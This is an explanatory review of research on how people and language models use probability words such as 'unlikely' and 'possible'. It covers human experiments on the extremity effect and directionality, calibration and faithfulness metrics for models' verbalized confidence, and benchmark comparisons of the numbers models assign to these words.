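# Do language models share human distortions when they express uncertainty in words?

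## Probability words, verbalized confidence and calibration

Language models often state risks in words. If a model tells a patient that a side effect of a new medicine is "unlikely", the patient has to guess what number, if any, the word stands for. People's guesses vary widely. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled six studies in which laypeople put a percentage on "unlikely". The average was 17.7%, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 85%. Official scales also give the word a fairly wide range. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares NATO's scale, where "unlikely" covers 10 to 40%, with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it covers 0 to 33%.

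Asking the chatbot what it meant may not help. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, put ten such words to four chatbots in March 2025. When they insisted on a single figure, the average for "unlikely" was 19.2%, close to the human one. When they wrote the question as a patient might, ChatGPT-4o gave no figure in 93.5% of its replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 30.9%. (Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates may well differ today.)

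A probability word is a word or phrase that states how probable something is, such as "unlikely". Probability words are one kind of uncertainty marker, a term for any wording that signals how sure the speaker is, including "I think". A hedge is an uncertainty marker that weakens a claim. Verbalized confidence is a model's statement of how likely its own answer is to be right. Researchers can ask for it in words (verbal elicitation) or as a number such as a percentage (numeric elicitation).

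Experiments on people have found three patterns that can't be seen in a table of average meanings. The extremity effect is the tendency to use certain probability words for values at or beyond the ends of a distribution. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) recount in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* that people who see that test batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours tend to say it is "possible" that a battery will last 3.5 hours, though very few did. Directionality is whether a probability word draws attention to an event happening or to it not happening. People take both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean roughly 20%, but Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that 97% of people explained "unlikely" with reasons against the event, while only 20% did so for "a small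 possibility". The frequency-probability gap is the difference between how often an outcome occurred, which people read correctly off a graph, and the higher probability they then give it. For example, people call a sea-level rise with a frequency of 10% "possible" and then put its probability at 50%.

### Reading, choosing and self-report

Whether language models share these human distortions is more than one question. To test reading, a researcher can give the model a probability word and ask what number it conveys. To test choosing, the researcher can supply the probability, or the data to work it out from, and see which word the model picks. To test self-report, the researcher can have the model answer a question and say how sure it is, then compare that wording with the model's actual chance of being right.

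*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) distinguishes how models interpret probability words from how reliably their expressed confidence tracks accuracy. Word choice should be treated separately from both, because people don't always use a probability word for the probability they say it means. They usually translate "possible" into a number somewhere near 50%, yet the same people use it for outcomes that occur 5 or 10% of the time. Testing only interpretation would not have revealed this extremity effect. So when a chatbot puts "unlikely" at 19.2% and people put it at 17.7%, the match is good evidence that the chatbot interprets the word as people do, but almost no evidence about which events it would call unlikely.

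A model's reports of its own confidence can be unreliable even when it correctly interprets probability words and applies them to known probabilities. It might read "almost certain" as 95% and choose it for a bag with 95 red balls in 100, but also use it for trivia answers that are right 60% of the time. Conversely, Liu and Cohan (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that a model might use "perhaps" unlike any human speaker, for instance whenever its confidence is high, and do so with perfect consistency. Readers would misunderstand it unless they had worked out how the model uses the word.

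Expressions of uncertainty also differ in what they are about. "This tablet is unlikely to cause a rash" concerns an event in the world, whereas "I'm fairly sure the leaflet gives a rate of 1 in 100" concerns the speaker's own answer. A model can be nearly certain that a risk is 20%, so it can consistently express low probability and high confidence in the same sentence. Grammar partly marks this difference. Teigen contrasts "it is uncertain" with "I am uncertain", and cites an experiment in which people declared themselves 70% certain that someone would win a race while saying that "it is 60% certain". But grammar is an unreliable guide. If a chatbot says "it is possible that the treaty dates from 1648", the phrasing is impersonal, but the date is already fixed, so "possible" can only describe the chatbot's knowledge.

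This matters for the comparison with people because which-outcome tasks, such as the battery experiment, concern events in the world, while the measures below mostly concern models' confidence in their own answers. So a model that overstates its confidence on trivia does not by itself show an extremity effect.

### Intrinsic confidence

Researchers judge a model's self-reported confidence against two standards. One is whether the answer was right. The other is intrinsic confidence, an estimate of the model's confidence based on its behaviour rather than on what it says about itself.

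The more direct estimate of a model's confidence uses token probabilities. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate at each position. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the simplest case, a multiple-choice question with options A to D. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to B, its confidence in B is 0.7. For open questions, researchers can let the model answer, ask it separately whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false".

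The alternative is to ask the same question many times and measure agreement. Liu and Cohan take a sentence from the model's answer, sample K further answers to the question, and have another language model judge which of them contradict the sentence. Then

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{K}$$

so that 3 contradictions in 10 give 0.7. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel in psychology, where one theory holds that people's feeling of certainty comes from how well the candidate answers in their own heads agree with each other.

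Both methods estimate the model's confidence rather than read a stored belief, and their estimates can differ. A high value does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples scores 1.0.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model says 75% on many questions and gets 75% of those questions right, it is calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the standard formula:

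$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the N answers are grouped into M bins by stated confidence, acc is the share of right answers in a bin, and conf is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its stated confidence is 90% on 60 of them, and it gets 45 of those right (75%). Its stated confidence is 60% on the other 40, and it gets 24 of those right (60%). The error is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so weighting them by size gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

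Even respectable calibration does not tell the reader which answers to doubt. That requires discrimination, meaning confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case: a model that puts 0.6 on every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the 100-question example scores only about 0.58, because 15 of its 31 wrong answers have the same 90% confidence as its best ones.

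Real systems do better than that, but not by enough to solve the problem. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding the less confident answers required discarding 52% of the correct ones. A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, reached an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions while its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

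Both measures require confidence as a number. When a model says "probably" instead, researchers have to convert the word to a number, often using values from studies of people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles a table of such values, with "very likely" at 0.853, "possible" at 0.464 and "unlikely" at 0.198. AUROC depends only on the order of the words, so a model whose "probably" is stronger than a human's gets the same score as long as the ranking is the same. ECE depends on the values themselves, so that model could look badly calibrated only because it uses the words differently from people. Ulmer and colleagues avoid the table by sorting markers into strengtheners ("I am sure") and weakeners and computing Yule's Y, which is 1 when strengtheners accompany only right answers and weakeners only wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is reversed.

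Faithfulness is the agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is true. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a judge model scores the decisiveness of each statement from 0 to 1, using examples that reflect how decisive people find various hedges. If "it is almost certainly Lisbon" scores 0.95 and resampling gives an intrinsic confidence of 0.70, the gap is 0.25. Averaging these gaps over a whole dataset would overstate the faithfulness of a model that always sounds sure and usually is, so researchers group the answers by intrinsic confidence and average across the groups. The resulting score is called the conditional mean faithfulness gap (cMFG).

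A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample and states it without hedging is faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. Conversely, a model that says it is 60% confident in every answer can be perfectly calibrated but quite unfaithful, if its answers to some questions never change and its answers to others change with every sample.

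Because the judge scores hedges by how people interpret them, a model can get a low faithfulness score either because its words do not follow its confidence or because it uses them consistently but with different meanings from the ones people give them. Liu and Cohan therefore compute marker internal confidence, the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses a given marker. If that average is 0.8 for "probably", then "probably" means 0.8 in that model's usage on that task. The remaining question is whether the value stays the same across tasks.

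### Two expectations about training

Language models first learn from human text and are then trained further to be useful assistants. Each stage suggests a different prediction about whether they share human distortions when they express uncertainty in words.

If writers routinely use "possible" for the largest value they can defend, a model that learns to continue their sentences should pick up the habit. Jackson and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis, that chatbots would copy lay readings of risk words because they learned from lay text. Ulmer and colleagues provide some evidence that models copy how often words are used. Markers that are common in collections of text are also common in chatbots' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53, although they could not establish that the chatbots had trained on those collections. These correlations provide little evidence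 about what models use the words for. Models may also have little opportunity to learn the extremity effect from text, since a sentence about what is "possible" seldom comes with the full distribution beside it.

The other prediction is that later training overrides such habits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, reward models scored plain statements above statements with strengtheners, and gave negative scores to statements with weakeners. Training on such scores would tend to make a model drop its hedges, whatever its earlier training text contained. RLHF appears to affect numbers more favourably. Another study in the same review found that models'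 stated percentages became better calibrated after RLHF, though their token probabilities became worse calibrated.

These predictions conflict for any single pattern, but each could hold for different patterns. Human readings of "unlikely" might have survived because later training never rewarded or penalized them, while the human readiness to hedge did not survive. A clean test would run the same task on one model before and after its later training.

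### Why "distortion" is a contested word

Calling the human patterns distortions assumes that a probability word should stand for a probability. Teigen has argued against that assumption for almost forty years. Teigen's prize lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (2025), describes a lottery with 1000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1000. When asked to complete "it is possible to win", 80% of a class wrote $1000. They wrote $1000 again when asked to complete "it is almost impossible to win". Both answers are sensible things to tell a ticket buyer, even though they look contradictory as points on a scale from 0 to 100%. The first describes how large the prizes get, and the second describes how rare the largest one is.

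Directionality has a similar defence. A doctor who says there is "some possibility" that a treatment will help is partly recommending it, and a patient may want to know that as much as the percentage. On this view, a model that reduced every probability word to a number would miss part of the word's meaning.

The defence works best when speaker and listener know the same facts, as Teigen's students knew the odds of the lottery. A listener who hears only that a battery can "possibly" last 3.5 hours may well take that to mean an even chance and buy the battery on that basis.

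The frequency-probability gap is the hardest distortion to defend, because people put a wrong number on data they have just read correctly. The best defence is that they mean a range. "3.5 hours" could be short for "up to 3.5 hours", and "1.5 hours" for "at least 1.5 hours", which is true of nearly every battery and deserves a high probability. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen tested this and found that only a minority of participants read the predictions that way, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest.

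## Experiments on how people use probability words

Researchers have mostly studied probability words by asking people what percentage a word stands for. Around 2013, Teigen and several co-authors began to use the which-outcome task. People see how often each outcome occurred in a test, and then fill in an outcome to complete a sentence that contains a probability word. The experimenter can then compare how often that outcome occurred with the percentage that people usually give for the word.

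Suppose a manufacturer tests 100 laptop batteries and gets the results below. (These are invented figures, but the experiments used data of much the same shape.)

| Battery life | Batteries lasting exactly this long | At least this long | At most this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| 2.5 hours | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 hours | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| 3.5 hours | 10 | 10 | 100 |

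A participant would see only the first two columns, usually as a bar chart, with a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". Most people write 3.5. For "it is certain" they write 1.5, and for "it is unlikely" they tend to write about 4, which is longer than any battery lasted. "Likely" is the only one of these terms for which most people give the most common value, 2.5 hours.

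The first three answers don't fit the usual translations. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), 43 Norwegian students translated the words into percentages, averaging 92% for "certain" and 53% for "possible". By those figures, nothing in the table is likely enough to be called "certain", and the closest match for "possible" is 2.5 hours, at 40%. But when 50 other people completed sentences about batteries, diets and shrinking jeans, 76 to 80% gave the minimum for "certain" and 73 to 77% gave the maximum for "possible".

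The answer for "certain" is easier to defend than it looks, because a battery that runs for 3 hours has also run for 1.5 hours. "The battery will last 1.5 hours" is therefore true of all 100 batteries if it means "at least 1.5 hours", but of only 10 if it means "exactly 1.5 hours".

People seem to have the first reading in mind. When Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon let them add a modifier, about three quarters put "at least" in the sentence with "certain", and about as many put "up to" in the one with "possible". Hardly anyone chose "exactly". This has an odd consequence for forecasts. "Tomorrow we will certainly have 2 mm of rain" sounds stronger than the same sentence without "certainly", but a listener has more reason to take it as a minimum and expect a wetter day. (Teigen and Juanchich (2024) note that researchers have rarely compared estimates marked "certain" with plain ones.)

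Reading the words as "at least" does not explain how people use "possible" and "unlikely". Juanchich and Sirota point out in *How much will the sea level rise?* that only 10% of batteries last at least as long as the maximum of 3.5 hours, while people say that "possible" means about 50%. No battery lasts at least 4 hours, while people say that "unlikely" means about 20%. Reading "possible" as "at most" gives too high a probability, since all 100 batteries lasted at most 3.5 hours, and it would be strange to call that merely possible. The simplest explanation is that people use "possible" to tell the listener how far the outcomes extend, with little regard to how often they occur.

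### What triggers the extremity effect

In a bell-shaped distribution the extreme values are also the rare ones, so the early results could not show whether people were responding to extremeness or rarity. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon separated the two properties by changing the shape of the distribution. Some participants saw data in which longer battery lives were steadily more common, so 3.5 hours was both the largest and the most frequent value. Others saw the reverse, so 3.5 hours was the largest value but the rarest. In the first group 87% chose 3.5 hours for "possible", as did 93% of the second. Anyone who reserved the word for rare outcomes would have chosen 1.5 hours in the first group.

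Frequency still has some effect. The researchers also tested U-shaped data, where both ends were common and the middle was rare. When the top value was the more common end, 90% of answers used it for "possible". When the bottom value was more common, only 54% used the top value and 39% used the bottom. One scenario in this experiment was deliberately meaningless, about "shmulps" with different numbers of "glomps". It produced the same pattern as the battery scenario, so people choose extremes even without a practical reason to care about them.

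People need to know which way the scale runs. In a scenario about how many days a letter takes from Norway to the United States, answers split between the fastest and the slowest delivery, presumably because some people were thinking about speed and others about delay.

Most of the effect disappears without a scale. Another set of participants read that someone had won a car from a collection that was 65% black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white, and had to name a colour that was "possible". Across four such scenarios, 84% of answers named the most frequent category, roughly as a translation into percentages would predict. Some attraction to rare outcomes remained, though. A quarter of answers for "entirely possible" and 37% for "not certain" named the rarest category, and very few named one in between.

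Percentages don't produce the effect either. When the sentence began "there is around a 50% chance", 92% of answers were intermediate values, although "possible" supposedly means about the same. With "around a 90% chance", 73% were intermediate, and only a minority chose the minimum, as they would for "certain". No battery life had a frequency near 90%, so these participants, like those completing "it is certain", had no value that matched the phrase. Most of them chose the most common value.

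### When people choose the word themselves

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the word or the percentage. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, tested whether people would still choose extreme values when free to choose for themselves. They showed 114 British adults a battery chart and a similar one for jeans that shrink in the wash, and asked them to fill in both the probability word and the value in each sentence.

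Only about 15% of the statements named an extreme value. Most named the most frequent value, and the most common words for it were "likely", "expected" and "probable". "Possible", "certain" and "unlikely" each appeared in 5% of statements or fewer.

Many participants in this first experiment struggled with the open format, and the researchers threw out 26% of the battery sentences and 31% of the jeans sentences because they made no sense. But the result held up when 121 Americans chose from drop-down lists, with extreme values in 18% and 23% of statements. It also held up with lopsided distributions, where the most frequent value was no longer in the middle. In that case, 70% of people chose the most frequent battery life and only 16% chose the midpoint, so people favored the most frequent value over the middle one.

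The lopsided version also gives some evidence of the extremity effect among people who chose the word themselves. Of those who chose "possible", "certain" or "unlikely" for the batteries, 44% paired it with an extreme value, compared with 1% of everyone else. For the jeans, the figures were 37% and 8%. The groups who chose these words were very small (nine people for the batteries), but the results agree with those of the larger experiments that supplied the word.

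The extremity effect occurs with particular words that people don't use very often when they describe a distribution. A language model that is given the battery data and calls 2.5 hours "likely" is doing what most people do. Even a model that fully shared the effect might seldom show it unprompted, so to test for it a researcher has to give the model "possible", "certain" or "unlikely" and see which value it fills in.

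Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen tested whether people give extreme answers only because a strange task forces them to. They showed 86 other people the distribution and a list of statements about it, and asked which statements were correct. Nearly everyone (98%) accepted that 2.5 hours was "likely", but 84% also accepted that 3.5 hours was "possible", 81% that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours, and 77% that 4 hours was "unlikely". They weren't agreeing with everything, since only 24% accepted that 3.5 hours was "very likely" and 12% that a battery "may" last 4 hours.

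The researchers then looked for what makes an extreme prediction attractive. They first had people rank the statements without seeing any data, but this mostly showed that people prefer statements that sound more certain. So they held certainty constant and had 93 people rank three versions: the battery will last 2.5 hours "on average", "up to" 3.5 hours, or "at least" 1.5 hours. People found the maximum more interesting than the average. They ranked the average as more useful than the minimum for both products, but as reliably more useful than the maximum only for the jeans. The minimum was no more interesting than the average for either product, so interest can explain why people mention maximums but not minimums.

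The listener also affects how people use probability words. In an earlier experiment that Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen recount, people completed a sentence about the possible rent for a flat. They gave the highest rent when talking to someone with a flat to let and the lowest when talking to someone looking for one, although the distribution and the word were the same. A test of language models that leaves the listener out of the prompt may therefore miss part of the behaviour or mix two opposite patterns.

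### The frequency-probability gap

People who described 2.5 hours as "likely" had picked the most frequent value on offer, but they still thought it was much more probable than it was. In the first free-choice experiment, the average estimate for the chosen value was 64%, while its average frequency was about 30%. Researchers had previously attributed such overestimates to the rarity of extreme outcomes, but that can't be the whole explanation if people also overestimate the probability of the most frequent value.

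The gap causes more harm when the value is extreme. In Juanchich and Sirota's four experiments on sea-level rise, 59% of the verbal predictions named an extreme outcome, and people's beliefs about climate change did not predict who made these predictions. In the earlier example from this work, people called a 10% outcome "possible" and then rated it at 50%. The same people chose the sentence and interpreted it, so a misunderstanding between speaker and listener cannot explain the gap. Adding a percentage to the word did not consistently close it.

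One can reasonably object to scoring these answers as errors. The sea level will rise only once, and people need not treat the share of climate model runs with a given outcome as the probability of that outcome. Juanchich and Sirota concede this, but argue that projections are the best benchmark available. The objection is much weaker for batteries, because the chart shows how a large sample of identical products performed.

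Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen's Experiment 2c tested another possibility, that people misread the chart. In it, 225 people completed a sentence with a range ("between ... and ... minutes") instead of a single value. They then estimated the probability that a battery would fall in that range and, on a separate page, how many of the tested batteries had done so. The frequency estimates followed the chart closely, correlating at 0.85 with the true figures, while the probability estimates correlated at only 0.44. The results for jeans were almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.45.

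The errors also went in both directions. People who had chosen only the most frequent interval estimated its frequency to within about one percentage point, on average, but overestimated its probability by 38 points for batteries and 40 for jeans. About a third of participants chose a range that covered every item in the test, so they should have answered 100%, but their probabilities were 12 to 14 points too low. The comparison slightly favours the frequency question, because it came with the chart and an instruction to use it. Even so, errors of 40 points in one direction and 12 in the other are hard to explain as carelessness with a chart people had just read.

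The researchers suspect that people choose the word first and then infer the number from it. Someone who has called 2.5 hours "likely" may reason that a likely outcome must have a probability of 60 or 70%. Asking for the number before the word would test this, but none of these experiments did. Another possible explanation is that people judge an outcome against the alternatives. A battery life with a frequency of 40% is much more common than any of the other four, which may make it feel more probable than not.

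People can answer such questions correctly in simpler settings. Teigen describes a gambling wheel experiment in which 97% of participants correctly gave the probability of their chosen sector as its share of the wheel. But when asked how certain they were that the sector would come up, only 57% gave that share. The frequency-probability gap probably depends more on the setting and the exact question than on a general inability to turn proportions into probabilities.

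The "at least" reading does not explain the gap either. When told that a battery is likely to last 2.5 hours, 70% of people took this to mean about 2.5 hours, 21% at least that long and 9% at most that long. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen also tested this less directly by asking 109 people which prediction had the best chance of coming true: that the battery will likely last 2, 2.5 or 3 hours. Anyone who read these as "at least" should have chosen 2 hours, because 90 batteries in the invented table lasted at least 2 hours and only 70 lasted at least 2.5. But 88% chose 2.5 hours.

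A language model could show either the frequency-probability gap or the extremity effect without the other. Testing for the gap requires asking the model both how often a value occurred and how probable that value is. If the model gets both wrong, it may just be bad at reading the data.

### Directionality

Teigen and Wibecke Brun tested directionality by having people finish sentences ending in "because". People mentioned a tennis player's skill to explain why the player had "a chance" of winning, but mentioned the opponent's skill to explain why the player's win was "uncertain". They regularly gave reasons on both sides only for phrases like "fifty-fifty".

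A related test checks whether a phrase fits better after "yes" or "no". If someone asks whether the player will win, "yes, it's possible" sounds natural and "no, it's possible" does not, while the reverse is true of "doubtful". American and Norwegian students judged various phrases after "yes", "no", "yes, but" and "no, but". Most of the phrases clearly fit one side or the other. Percentages were more ambiguous, though students more often matched even low ones with "yes" or "yes, but".

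Directionality is separate from whether the event is good or bad, though the two are easily confused. "A high risk of death" is directionally positive because it points towards the death occurring, while "it is unlikely that you are infected" is directionally negative, even though it is good news. Adding "very" usually shows a term's direction, because it pushes a positive term up the scale ("very likely") and a negative one down ("very unlikely").

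The practical effects can be large. In one of Teigen and Brun's experiments, participants advised a patient who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean about 30 to 35%. Among those given the probability as a number, 58% advised her to try it. Teigen and Brun (2003) also found that people rate positive phrases as more optimistic when the outcome is desirable.

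*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) examined how expressing a forecast in words or numbers affects what people think of the speaker. Participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). They then imagined acting on the forecast and finding out what happened. They thought less of the adviser who had said "unlikely" than of the one who had given the number if the stock rose, but more of that adviser if it fell. With "likely" and the corresponding percentages, the format made no difference.

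Collins and Mandel favour the explanation that people hear "unlikely" as "don't buy", and credit or blame the adviser for that advice even though the adviser never gave it. "A 20% chance" leaves it less clear what to do. Their second experiment, with 601 people, supports this. Participants rated the words as clearer about the adviser's recommendation than about the probability, and the reverse for the numbers. Once the researchers took into account whether a clear recommendation had turned out well, the forecast's accuracy was almost unrelated to the adviser's credibility (the remaining correlations were 0.04 for numbers and −0.03 for words).

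Participants in that experiment translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, far above the 25% it was supposed to match, so the word and the number were not really equivalent. But this counts against the obvious rival explanation, that "unlikely" hurt or helped the adviser more because people took it to mean a lower probability.

Directionality also affects how people combine two opinions. If two advisers both say that something is "rather likely", some listeners conclude that it is "quite likely", and if both say "rather unlikely", some conclude that it is "quite unlikely". Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, showed that which way the estimate shifts depends on the directionality of the phrase rather than on whether the probability is high or low. When two forecasters each call a price rise "not completely certain", it seems less probable, although neither has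 given a particularly low estimate.

When a probability has risen from 30 to 60%, speakers tend to call the event "probable", but when it has fallen from 90 to 60%, they tend to call it "not certain". The phrase therefore carries some information about the earlier estimate, or about what the speaker thinks the listener expects. This makes directionality hard to test in a language model with isolated questions. A model shown only "60%" has nothing to compare it with, so its choice of "probable" would not show whether it uses directionality as people do.

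### Severity, politeness and "I am certain"

People take the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, whose work Teigen reviews, attribute it to politeness. Doctors who think a tumour is probably malignant may say it is "possibly" malignant, and save "probably" for when they are quite sure. Patients who expect this tact infer a higher probability than the word suggests, and they adjust more when the news is worse because they have reason to expect more tact.

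Patients often recognize when a doctor is tactfully understating a serious risk. When they don't, they underestimate it. They may also overestimate a risk by assuming the doctor was being tactful when the doctor meant "possibly" literally. Sometimes the need to warn people competes with politeness. The text on a cigarette packet has to alarm the reader, so a reader who assumed that every statement about a severe outcome was understated would misjudge it.

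A language model might show the severity effect when interpreting words, by reading "possibly" as a higher probability when the illness is worse, or when choosing them, by using a milder word for a worse illness at the same known probability. People seem to interpret the words this way because speakers choose milder ones for worse illnesses. A model could have learned either habit from human text without the other.

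Teigen reviews work by Ülkümen and colleagues that compares "likely", "chance" and "probability" with "sure", "confident" and "certain". In two volumes of the *New York Times*, writers used the first group more often with numbers and outside evidence, and the second more often for subjective judgments and for facts about the past that someone could in principle know. In an experiment, people explained why they were some percentage "confident" by mentioning their knowledge, memory or skill. When they explained why an outcome was some percentage "likely", they talked more about frequencies and other things outside their control.

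"Certain" can describe the speaker, as in "I am certain", or the world, as in "it is certain". Listeners respond to the difference, though researchers have disagreed about how. One proposal was that people would trust "I am 70% sure" more than "there is a 70% chance", because the speaker takes responsibility for it, and would also blame the speaker more for a mistake. But in a later experiment on expressions of uncertainty, people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain".

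All the which-outcome sentences use the impersonal form, so their results for "it is certain" may not carry over to "I am certain".

### Useful information or a source of error

Psychologists disagree about whether directionality should influence listeners. People take more risks after positive phrases and fewer after negative ones. *The rational side of decision "bias" based on verbal probabilities*, by Gu, Honda and colleagues, questions whether this is a bias. The behavior looks irrational only if the phrases carry no information beyond the probability, but speakers choose them according to what they expected or what they would advise. Teigen, borrowing a term from research on framing, says that the phrase "leaks" information about the speaker. For example, a patient who hears that recovery is "not certain" may correctly infer that the doctor was more hopeful last week, which "60%" would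 not have revealed.

Collins and Mandel argue that some speakers shouldn't use probability words to imply advice, though they don't dispute that listeners pick it up. An intelligence analyst, for example, is supposed to tell a minister how probable an attack is and leave the policy to the minister. If "unlikely" also works as advice to do nothing, the analyst has influenced the decision in a way that is easy to deny afterwards. Collins and Mandel would have experts give forecasts as numbers, and give advice openly with arguments for it.

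The case for leakage also assumes that speakers choose their words freely. Scientists writing reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often can't, because the panel's official scale prescribes "unlikely" for low probabilities and has no positive phrase such as "a small probability". Yet across eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich and colleagues found that people perceived less scientific consensus behind outcomes described with negative terms like "unlikely" than behind ones described with positive terms like "a small probability". They were treating a convention as a sign of what the scientists thought. Chatbot users could make the same mistake if the chatbot used "unlikely" rather than "a small chance" only because "unlikely" was more common in its training text.

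## What numbers models attach to probability words

Most comparisons of models with people test how models interpret probability words. The researcher asks a model what percentage a word stands for and compares the answer with people's. This test is easy to run and works on any chatbot, but the result depends on how the researcher phrases the question and which people the model is compared with.

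Some researchers present the probability word on its own. Others put it in a sentence ("they will likely launch before us") or attribute it to a speaker ("Maria believes it is likely that her flight will land around 6pm"). Sentences are more natural, but the model may estimate the event's probability itself instead of interpreting the word.

Two human benchmarks recur. Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990) collects average translations of 52 probability words from 20 studies, mainly of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most words differed only modestly between studies. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. The other benchmark is Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's 2019 survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, recruited through social media, which the University of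 Illinois published as *Perception of Probability Words*. The median answer for "likely" was 70%, with the middle half of answers between 65 and 75%. For "unlikely" the median was 20%, with the middle half between 10 and 30%. The survey did not include "possible".

So one benchmark is decades old and the other is small, but better data now exist. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) has estimates for 19 probability words from more than 5,000 participants in an online quiz. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, also by Kucharski, reports that people still give widely different numbers for the same word, and that more than half of their estimates were multiples of ten. None of the model studies below used this dataset.

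### Eleven words, 19 models

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) compares 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The researchers gave each model eleven words, from "impossible" to "certain", one at a time and out of context, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. They repeated each word ten times. The prompt stated that higher numbers mean more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests.

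On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do. Their numbers nearly matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to be higher for the other words. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

That difference means less than it appears to, because people's answers for "possible" cluster near zero and near 50, and their average of 37 may describe few of them. A model that answers 51 could simply have adopted the higher of the two readings. Its answer is also close to the 46% in the pooled table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, which rests on more than 2,600 answers, and to the Norwegian students' 53%.

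The researchers then repeated the test and asked for a short explanation with each number. Individual models mostly became more consistent, but their numbers didn't move closer to people's, and a few small models' numbers moved further away for "possible" and "probable". Some models became less consistent on particular words. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same number for "possible" every time when they answered directly, but a range of numbers when they also gave an explanation. Asking for explanations may have brought out both human readings of the word, but the researchers didn't test whether the answers formed two clusters.

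Other erratic answers came from misunderstanding the question. When asked about "almost certain", GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how often the text of the prompt would appear in ordinary writing, and once answered 1. Because each model gave only ten answers per word, a 1 in place of a 95 lowers its average for that word by more than nine points.

### Opposites that don't add up to 100

If "likely" means 80% and "unlikely" means 20%, the two words divide the scale evenly. Petridis and colleagues measured how far each pair of opposites departs from this with

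$$D(w, \bar{w}) = \mu(w) + \mu(\bar{w}) - 100$$

where μ(w) is the average number given for a word and μ(w̄) the average for its opposite. A value of zero means that the pair adds up to exactly 100.

| Pair | D for models | D for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |

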